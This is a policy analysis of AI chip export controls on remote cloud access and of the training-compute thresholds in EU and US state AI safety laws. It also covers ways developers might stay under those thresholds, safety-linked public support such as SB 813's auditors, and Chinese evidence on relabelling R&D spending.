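**Data centres inside the United States.** The rule does not cover computing power rented from a US site, as National Law Review notes. BIS gives no policy reason for this exemption, which follows from how export law works. A chip in Texas has not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese laboratory could therefore rent 10,000 chips in the United States without the licence that the same rental would require in Malaysia.

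The rule has no safeguards for such rentals. The US government can investigate providers in the United States more easily than those abroad, which gives some protection, but only if it knows whom to investigate. Some Chinese demand may move to the United States as a result. The shift will probably be limited, because customers worried about being watched or cut off have good reason to avoid American data centres. If the shift is large, the rule will have moved the rentals without reducing them.

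**Commercial recommender systems.** Online shops and social networks use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempts computing power for these recommender systems because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and it cannot generate new content. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

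The conditions are strict as written, but the exemption depends on declared use, the easiest condition to meet by changing a description (Section 1). Chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a report filed at the start cannot show how they are used six months later. Regular records of the workload would be a better safeguard.

Even honest use of the exemption could weaken the rule. Suppose a Chinese company has 50,000 suitable chips at home and uses 20,000 of them for recommendations. If it moves that work to Malaysia, where there is no limit on how many chips it can rent for recommendations, it frees 20,000 chips at home for training. The obstacles are practical, such as slower responses for users in China and Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad. These obstacles matter less for services whose users are outside China, but those services probably run mostly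 on chips abroad already.

**US-headquartered recipients in five countries.** The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The exemption is presumably meant to let American cloud companies keep building there. Suppliers that use it must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information.

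The exemption removes only the licence requirement that depends on the destination. An American company that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia still comes under section 744.24, so the exemption does not let a Chinese company avoid the rule by renting from an American one.

The rule gives American companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for a licence even if they have no Chinese customers. A Malaysian operator could respond by providing the building and electricity while an American company owns the chips and runs the service. This would fit the rule's purpose only if the American company really controlled the chips and was not just a shell company with an American parent. Demand could also move to countries not on the list, though BIS can add to it. Holland & Knight reports a separate licence requirement for the United Arab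 Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved entities.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a fair description for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for goods intended for a forbidden use, and it can argue that the new requirement covers another such use.

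BIS's case is weaker for chips that are already installed. A Thai operator that signs a Chinese customer exports nothing and hands over no hardware. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be claiming power over services foreign companies provide outside the United States, after years of advising that such services were not subject to its regulations. BIS can reply that export law already treats a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. That idea fits a machine moved from a hospital to a weapons laboratory. It is unclear whether it also fits a chip that does the same calculations for a different client.

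BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act makes its position harder to defend. WilmerHale says BIS backed the bill apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025 and told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access.

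The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would extend BIS's authority to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. BIS would still have to write rules before any rental was banned. Because the bill concerns access rather than shipment, it could also give BIS a basis for covering data centres inside the United States.

By mid-November the bill had been in the Senate for more than ten months, and the Senate was due to adjourn in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

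Passing the bill would give future rules a firmer legal basis, but it would also help companies argue that BIS had lacked the power before. If the bill lapses, opponents of the rule can say that Congress considered granting the power and did not, though that argument is weaker than it sounds because bills fail for many reasons, including lack of time. Either way, a court may not settle the matter soon, because the companies with the most to gain from a challenge also need BIS's permission to buy chips and may be reluctant to sue.

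### First reactions

Nvidia began limiting its customers' Chinese business before the rule appeared. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia verbally advised data-centre clients to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under future contracts. CNBC's sources described a firmer policy, under which Nvidia would not currently sell to clients that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

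The condition resembles BIS's reading of the older requirement, but it does little to keep a large provider below the new threshold. A provider with 10,000 H100s in one data centre could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition. Those 4,900 chips total 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the amount that triggers a licence.

Nvidia also warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. Tom's Hardware reports that partners must join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. This could help Nvidia check what its customers say about their chips, but Nvidia is not an independent inspector, because it earns more when its customers expand. Nvidia was also under pressure for other reasons. The Associated Press reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive days before the rule came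 out, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed.

Cloud providers were unhappy even with Nvidia's milder condition. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reports one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." The new threshold will probably do more harm, at least to large providers. It also affects companies that own no chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centres to check for Chinese customers too, because a borrower's main source of income could now need a US licence.

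BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. A week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records could help show whether chips have left the country, but not who rents them. For example, if a data centre imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough power for 2,000, it may have sent the rest abroad.

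Chinese demand may already have been moving beyond South-East Asia. On 5 November, CNBC reported that Moonshot had tried to access Nvidia chips through data centres in Europe. European countries are not among the five that now need a destination licence, but section 744.24 applies there too. A European provider could still rent Moonshot up to 757 H100s without a licence under that section if it had no other restricted customers and Moonshot used no more than half the data centre.

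## Training-compute thresholds in AI safety law

A developer at the remote-access limit of 12 million TPP would need about a decade to perform 10²⁶ operations. Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same total as a threshold for which AI models they cover, and the European Union uses a lower one, 10²⁵. These laws allow developers to train large models but require them to assess risks, report serious incidents and disclose information. Each threshold is a notch, meaning that a developer just below it avoids most of these duties. Several techniques improve a model while adding little to the official compute count.

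### Why laws count operations

Regulators need to pick out the models most likely to cause serious harm before anyone knows what those models can do. Training compute helps because models trained with more of it tend to make fewer errors and have more capabilities, a pattern known as a scaling law. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is the best first filter. A developer can estimate it at little expense before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the result without learning secret details of the model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies.

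For many large language models, the count is about

*C* = 6*PD*

where *P* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the EU's AI Act. A model with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Unlike TPP, this count ignores the bit length of the operations.

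Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and base the required safeguards on evaluations of those models.

### Four laws compared

The table's California entries come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, and its Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York entries are less certain because they rely on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of California's law and New York's amended act.

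| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Same as California | Close to California's |
| Affiliates' revenue | Not relevant | Counted | Counted | Close to California's |
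| Fine-tuning | Counted, with a separate one-third test for other companies | Counted | Counted | Close to California's |
| Research exemption | Models used for research, development or prototyping before release | None in the definitions | None in the definitions | Unconfirmed |
| Open-model exemption | From some duties, and only for models without systemic risk | None in the definitions | None in the definitions | Unconfirmed |

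The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning a serious effect on, for example, public safety, fundamental rights or the EU market. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not reclassify a model because of its safeguards. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU cutoff is therefore less rigid in both directions than those in California and Illinois, where a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ falls outside the definition however capable it is.

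The two state laws have two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each model it releases and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

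The EU's exemption for open models is limited. It removes the duties to write technical documentation and, for providers outside the EU, to appoint a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without charge, so a licence that requires permission above a certain number of monthly users does not qualify. The reasoning is that publishing a model's weights already provides transparency. Publishing them does not reduce systemic risk, so the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

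The EU also has a lower threshold, which spares researchers because most academic models fall below it. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose", and therefore subject to basic duties, if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission initially proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had built purely for research, did not represent the models the law should cover. Capability can also override this threshold, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10²⁴ operations.

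### Four ways to do more with less training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a threshold. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and the state laws, so its US recommendations concern a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked.

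| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but the extra compute may go uncounted | Count it above 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Up to about 90% | Cover any model whose "teacher" is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Halve the threshold, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious |
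| Extra inference compute | About 99% for most tasks | Add the equivalent amount of training compute |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions or to behave safely, usually at less than 1% of the original cost. But a developer could also stop a training run at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and call the next 3 × 10²⁵ "fine-tuning". Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest amount that reliably changes general ability. In earlier experiments, a model's error on new text (its "test loss") varied by about 1% from chance alone, so they require an improvement of 2%. Error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives

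0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. At roughly $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, that much fine-tuning costs $15 million, so few small organisations would reach the limit.

California and Illinois went further and count all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that a developer applies. Pistillo and Villalobos had warned against counting everything, because a developer just under the threshold would have a reason to skimp on training that makes a model safer, although at 1% of the total this would rarely matter. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out altogether. In 2024, the largest fine-tuning share they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14%, so a 15% rule would not have affected any such model they knew of.

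Counting the operations solves only part of the problem, because a little fine-tuning can have a large effect. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can have as much effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Model reuse means using an existing model to train another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Kickstarting also uses a teacher but lets the student surpass it, and reincarnation reuses earlier work in reinforcement learning. The student's total does not include the teacher's training compute. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

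The estimate of a 90% saving is the weakest of the four. It relies partly on students that are a tenth of the teacher's size, but a smaller student may also be less capable. The kickstarting and reincarnation results compare models at equal performance, but they come from reinforcement learning. The paper's chart shows that the best distilled language models match ordinary models with 60% less compute, which would justify dividing the threshold by 2.5 rather than ten.

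Unreleased teacher models are a bigger gap in the EU's law than in California's or Illinois's. Both states cover a company once it starts training a model above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it releases the model, and large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the AI Act, a model used only for research and development does not yet count as a general-purpose model. However, the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product. Producing training data for a commercial student model might count as such a use, but the Commission's guidelines leave this open.

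With model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on, and the state laws count "material modifications" to an earlier model. A developer can therefore no longer avoid the threshold by splitting the work into two stages that each fall below it. Expansion can still reduce the total compute, because an expanded model may need only half as many operations to reach the same performance as one trained from scratch.

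A trained model gives better answers when it uses more inference compute, for example to generate many attempts at a problem and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In maths and coding, extra inference compute can replace an even larger increase in training compute, but each answer becomes far more expensive.

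One paper's proposal to add the compute used to run a model to its training total would be hard to apply. A user can run the same model once or a thousand times, so the developer cannot know during training which total to report. The paper acknowledges that regulators would also have to watch hundreds of much smaller models.

Fine-tuning and staged expansion can hide operations from the count, although better definitions have largely fixed that. Distillation, efficient expansion and extra inference instead get more capability from each counted operation. Dividing the threshold by a fixed number for every such technique would require constant revision, since compute savings vary widely between methods. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as gradual progress rather than evasion, and recommend that regulators review the threshold periodically. Periodic review seems more workable, although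 the threshold can become outdated between reviews.

### One model family under the EU rules

Suppose a company trains a model called Large with the 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens used above. The company then uses Large to generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic training text and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about 2*P* operations, a third as many as training on one.

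| Work on Large | Operations, × 10²⁴ | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 | Yes |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text | 1.0 | Yes, including discarded text |
| Fine-tuning on the 0.5 trillion tokens kept | 0.3 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 | Yes |
| Research experiments that only taught the staff something | 2.0 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 0.3 | No |
| Counted total | 10.3 | |

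At 1.03 × 10²⁵, Large is just over the threshold. If the company had published the synthetic text, it could apparently have left out the 1.0 × 10²⁴ spent generating it and reported 9.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Publishing the text would give competitors a useful dataset, so few companies would do it just to lower their count.

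The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the provider's estimate. A company that honestly reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ could have a true total as high as 11.7 × 10²⁴. Some tolerance is unavoidable when a company has to estimate the total before training starts, but this allowance makes the threshold far less precise than the synthetic data does.

The company next trains Small, a student model with 10 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 2 trillion tokens that Large generated privately. Training Small takes 0.72 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating Large's tokens takes another 0.4 × 10²⁴. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher, so Small's total is 1.12 × 10²⁴, about a ninth of the threshold. Including that compute would raise the total to 11.4 × 10²⁴, above the threshold.

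The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. If the company had made Small by compressing Large, the duties attached to Large would probably still apply. But Small had its own main training run, so it is more likely a separate model with only the basic duties.

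A company that modifies another company's model on its own account becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The table applies the test to Large and to an invented rival model trained with 8.0 × 10²⁴, which is below the systemic-risk threshold.

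| Original model, × 10²⁴ | One-third limit | Other company adds | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 10.3 | 3.43 | 3.0 | 13.3 | No new provider |
| Large, 10.3 | 3.43 | 3.5 | 13.8 | New provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| Rival, 8.0 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 10.5 | No new provider |
| Rival, 8.0 | 2.67 | 2.7 | 10.7 | New provider, with systemic-risk duties |

In the third case, the combined model exceeds 10²⁵ but nobody has systemic-risk duties, because the original company stayed below the threshold and the second added too little compute to become a provider. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, since adding a third to 7.5 × 10²⁴ gives 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate the model, and it describes the one-third test as indicative.

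If three companies in sequence each added 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Large, the total would nearly double, to 19.3 × 10²⁴, without any of them crossing the one-third limit. The guidelines do not specify that successive modifications are counted together, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos would apply their 15% limit to the combined modifications. The original provider cannot use this route by hiring contractors, because work done on its behalf counts as its own.

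The Commission chose a third because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly. Under the formula behind the 15% limit, a third more compute lowers the error by about 4%, twice the change Pistillo and Villalobos were looking for. The higher limit protects small companies that adapt existing models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

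California and Illinois have no one-third test. California's definition depends on how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude a company that adds a little training to somebody else's large model. Illinois's definition omits those words, so it is less clear whether such a company is excluded there.

### Has anyone stayed below a threshold on purpose?

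Legal scholars have predicted that developers would try to stay under compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Sandra Wachter's warning that the EU threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

The available counts cannot show whether models bunch just below a compute threshold, because they cover only models above it. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ operations, and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. A handful now exceed 10²⁶, and analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

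It also needs accurate measurements. Sallee and Slemrod had official ratings for the cars they studied, but many AI developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that its developer deliberately held at 9 × 10²⁴ could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 18 × 10²⁴. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models just below 10²⁵.

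The switching condition suggests that avoidance is more likely among second-tier developers whose plans fall slightly above a threshold than among the leading developers. By the same formula, a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut back to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and accept an error about 1.4% higher, which is hardly more than chance variation. One that planned to use 4 × 10²⁵ would have to accept an error 23% higher. The leading developers therefore have little reason to stay below the EU threshold, and they have less each year because their rivals keep using more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold annually, so a company that held its total constant for a year would end up using about a quarter as much as its rivals.

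Even a cluster of models below the threshold would not prove avoidance, because developers have strong commercial reasons to use less training compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run. If customers generate 100 trillion tokens with Large, it performs 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice its counted training total. Small would do the same work with 2 × 10²⁴. Distilling Large into Small therefore saves more computation in use than training required, regardless of the law. Chinese developers may also train smaller models because export controls limit their supply of chips.

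A better test would compare periods and places. If the EU law caused the cluster, it should appear after the threshold became known, at 10²⁵ but not at other round figures, and mainly among companies that sell in Europe. The EU's AI Office is best placed to collect the data. Providers of general-purpose models above 10²³ must document their training and supply the records on request, unless the models are open and exempt. Companies with models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to notify anyone, so the office would have to request their records.

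### Capability tests and company-level tests

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to get around because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker and so less risky model. This argument works well for a developer that simply cuts a training run short, but less well for distillation and extra inference, which can make a model more capable without a matching increase in its own training compute.

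A capability test measures what regulators care about. An early draft of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have included a distilled model as capable as its teacher. But a developer cannot be sure of a model's score before training it, and legislators dropped the test from the final bill.

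Capability tests also have gaps. The result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. A developer that wants a low score can test a model without the tools or extra inference that its customers will use, which costs less than redesigning a training run. A benchmark threshold would also create a new incentive to score just below it.

The EU's legal standard is already partly a capability test, because a provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not match "the most advanced models". The Commission expects that standard to rise as the field advances, so a model could leave the category because others had overtaken it, without becoming safer. A standard based on a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, would avoid this gap but would be much harder to measure.

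Heim and Koessler propose combining compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. Neither can replace compute as the first filter, because evaluations come late and nobody knows before release how many users a model will have.

Company-level tests depend on who built the model. They suit duties such as protecting model weights or handling reports from employees, which a company does once for all its models. They could also close the distillation gap if a company that had trained one frontier model owed duties for everything it released. The California and Illinois laws do not require this. They apply their revenue test only to developers that already meet the compute test, and a large developer's risk plan has to cover only its frontier models.

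A company can avoid the heavier duties by staying under either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. A new company with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a risk plan or, in Illinois, undergo an audit. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

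An established company cannot get under the revenue limit by moving a model into a subsidiary, because both states add up the revenue of all companies under common control. A company with $450 million in revenue is over the limit if its subsidiary has another $80 million. It could sell control of the subsidiary, but it would be giving up a business to avoid some paperwork. A large investor's revenue does not count if the investor lacks control, even if it is a cloud company that finances the developer and supplies its chips.

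A law could instead apply the heavier duties to any company that meets either test. That would cover the well-funded newcomer, but also every company with $500 million in revenue, including supermarket chains, unless the law limited the revenue test to AI developers. A test based on spending on AI development would fit better, though companies could then reclassify some of that spending as ordinary computing.

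By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour keeping compute as the first filter, even if the threshold changes.

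## Subsidised computing and support tied to safety

The safety laws in the last section require some developers to take precautions. Governments can also offer developers benefits, such as free computing time, money or protection from lawsuits. Developers try to avoid rules that impose duties, but they try to qualify for benefits, sometimes just by describing their work differently. The best-measured example of such relabelling comes from a Chinese tax cut for firms that spend enough on research.

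### Free time on European supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body, buys supercomputers and gives researchers and companies time on them. By April 2026 it had bought 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 "AI Factories", which offer computing time and technical help (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Three of its offers illustrate different ways a public programme can choose its users.

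| | Playground access | AI and data-intensive access | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | Small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and new industrial users | AI and data-intensive projects | One project to train a very large model |
| Location and ownership | European | Established or located in the EU or an associated country | Established in the EU and under EU control |
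| Selection | First come, first served | Technical review and peer review | One winner |
| Award | A small amount for one to three months | One year | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for one year |

A German subsidiary of an American company is established in the EU, so it seems to meet the location test for AI and data-intensive access. It could not win the Grand Challenge, because applicants must also be under EU control, according to DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. US export rules similarly distinguish a buyer's location from its ultimate parent's.

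The Playground's size test is loose. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the scheme as being for small companies, start-ups and "entry level users", so a large company trying a supercomputer for the first time might also fit. Staff check eligibility and technical needs within two working days. A large group could perhaps apply through several small subsidiaries, but it would gain little. An award of 5,000 hours would be worth about $9,000 at $1.83 per chip-hour, the price implied by Tencent's Japanese contract, so a quick check is reasonable.

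The Grand Challenge is valuable enough for a company to restructure to qualify. Its conditions are correspondingly stricter, including experience with models of at least 400 billion parameters. The longer research awards also get more scrutiny than the Playground. EuroHPC JU has outside experts judge those applications on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan.

Because the computing time is free, a user could profit by passing it on to somebody who does not qualify. The general duties EuroHPC JU lists for AI Factory users are to acknowledge the programme in publications, help publicise it and submit a final report. None of these covers resale or sharing, although individual calls can add conditions. The report is also a weak check on who did the work, because the user writes it.

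The AI and data-intensive call indirectly makes it harder for a shell company to apply on somebody else's behalf, because the lead researcher must have an employment contract with the applicant that lasts at least three months beyond the award. The supercomputer's operator can see which accounts use the machine but, like a cloud provider, cannot easily tell who commissioned the work.

EuroHPC JU is also preparing to buy time on machines it will not run. In July 2026 it opened its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The chosen consortia will build and operate large AI computing centres, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. This arrangement needs one eligibility rule for the companies that own the centres and another for the users who receive the public share of the time.

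### Paying for work and rewarding conduct

A government can tie support to safety in two ways. It can give grants or free computing time directly for safety work, such as alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It can also offer developers something they want for other reasons, such as a permit, a public contract or legal protection, on condition that they behave safely.

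A developer that wants a research grant has a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work, while one that wants a conditional benefit has a reason to meet the condition as cheaply as possible. Suppose a government requires $1 million of safety tests from any company that bids for a contract worth $20 million in profit. Every serious bidder will run the tests, at little cost to the government, but each will look for the least demanding tests that count.

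The Frontier AI Grand Challenge already attaches conditions to its support. The winner must commit to comply with the EU AI Act, but this condition probably changes little, since a company that sells a large model in the EU must obey the Act anyway. The winner must also commit to open science, which may have more effect.

### What SB 813 gives a developer

California's SB 813 originally offered a much stronger reward for safe conduct. Under the March 2025 version, a private body chosen by the state's attorney general could certify an AI model. If the model later harmed somebody, its developer could defeat a resulting lawsuit by showing that the model was certified at the time. This amounted to civil immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

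Legislators weakened this protection in stages, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The next version required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This was a much smaller benefit, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. Later versions dropped the presumption too.

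Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Under it, the state will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. The bill does not certify developers or their models, so no developer gets legal protection from a certificate. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

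That sentence may still help an audited developer. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear. The wording refers to having had an audit and does not require a good result. An audit that found serious faults would presumably also be relevant, and could hurt a developer that had not fixed them. This makes it harder to benefit from a token audit, but also gives a careless developer a reason not to commission an audit.

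The payment rule has a similar weakness. A developer may pay a designated auditor at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so auditors known for leniency may get more work. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from 2029 and bars them from audits in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

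None of this can affect a lawsuit until the state identifies the standards. SB 813 gave the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors. Newsom then brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing auditors inside leading AI companies.

Virginia enacted a similar framework for verification organisations in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature would require such organisations to define an acceptable level of risk and propose ways to measure whether a model meets it.

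### China's tax cut for research spending

Safety-linked benefits are few and new, so the closest good evidence comes from support for research in general. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that taxes approved high-tech firms at 15%. The normal rate has been 25% since a reform in 2008. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its revenue on research and development (R&D), meet conditions on its products and workforce, and pass a special audit.

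The R&D condition is a notch, meaning that a firm gets the full tax cut if it reaches the threshold and none if it falls just short. For a hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million, approval would cut annual tax from 7.5 million yuan to 4.5 million. At that size, the firm must spend 3% of sales on R&D to qualify. If it already spends 2.9%, another 300,000 yuan of R&D would save it 3 million in tax. If it spends 2%, the extra research would cost 3 million yuan, as much as it saves in a year. If the authorities did not notice, relabelling 3 million yuan of office expenses as research would cost the firm far less.

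Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011 that cover about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. They found clear bunching at the thresholds, which differ by firm size.

| | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales, million yuan | Below 50 | 50 to 200 | Above 200 |
| R&D needed, share of sales | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | 10% | 17% | 25% |
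| Firms within reach of the threshold that stayed below it, 2011 | 80% | 57% | 50% |
| Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold, share of sales | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Each group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to join InnoCom and did not visibly bunch. After the 2008 reform ended those rates, they began to bunch at 3%. It is hard to explain both patterns without the tax cut.

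To estimate the rise in reported R&D, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to data from firms too far from the threshold to be affected, much as Sallee and Slemrod did for cars. They then compared the average R&D implied by the curve with the actual average.

Chinese accounting rules made it possible to look for relabelling because firms report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, alongside items such as travel and office salaries. If a firm relabels travel spending as R&D, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Those other expenses dropped sharply at each threshold, and for large firms the drop equalled about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

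Firms could also have raised their R&D share by under-reporting sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. One likely reason is that the tax authority has invoices from both sides of each sale. Relabelling a travel bill as R&D, by contrast, needs no false invoice, because the money was spent.

The drop in expenses alone does not measure relabelling, because firms that choose to cross a threshold may differ from those that do not. The researchers therefore built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do, how much other spending to relabel, and whether to join the programme. They fitted it to large firms, which do more than 80% of the R&D. On average, 24.2% of the R&D these firms reported in order to qualify was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth.

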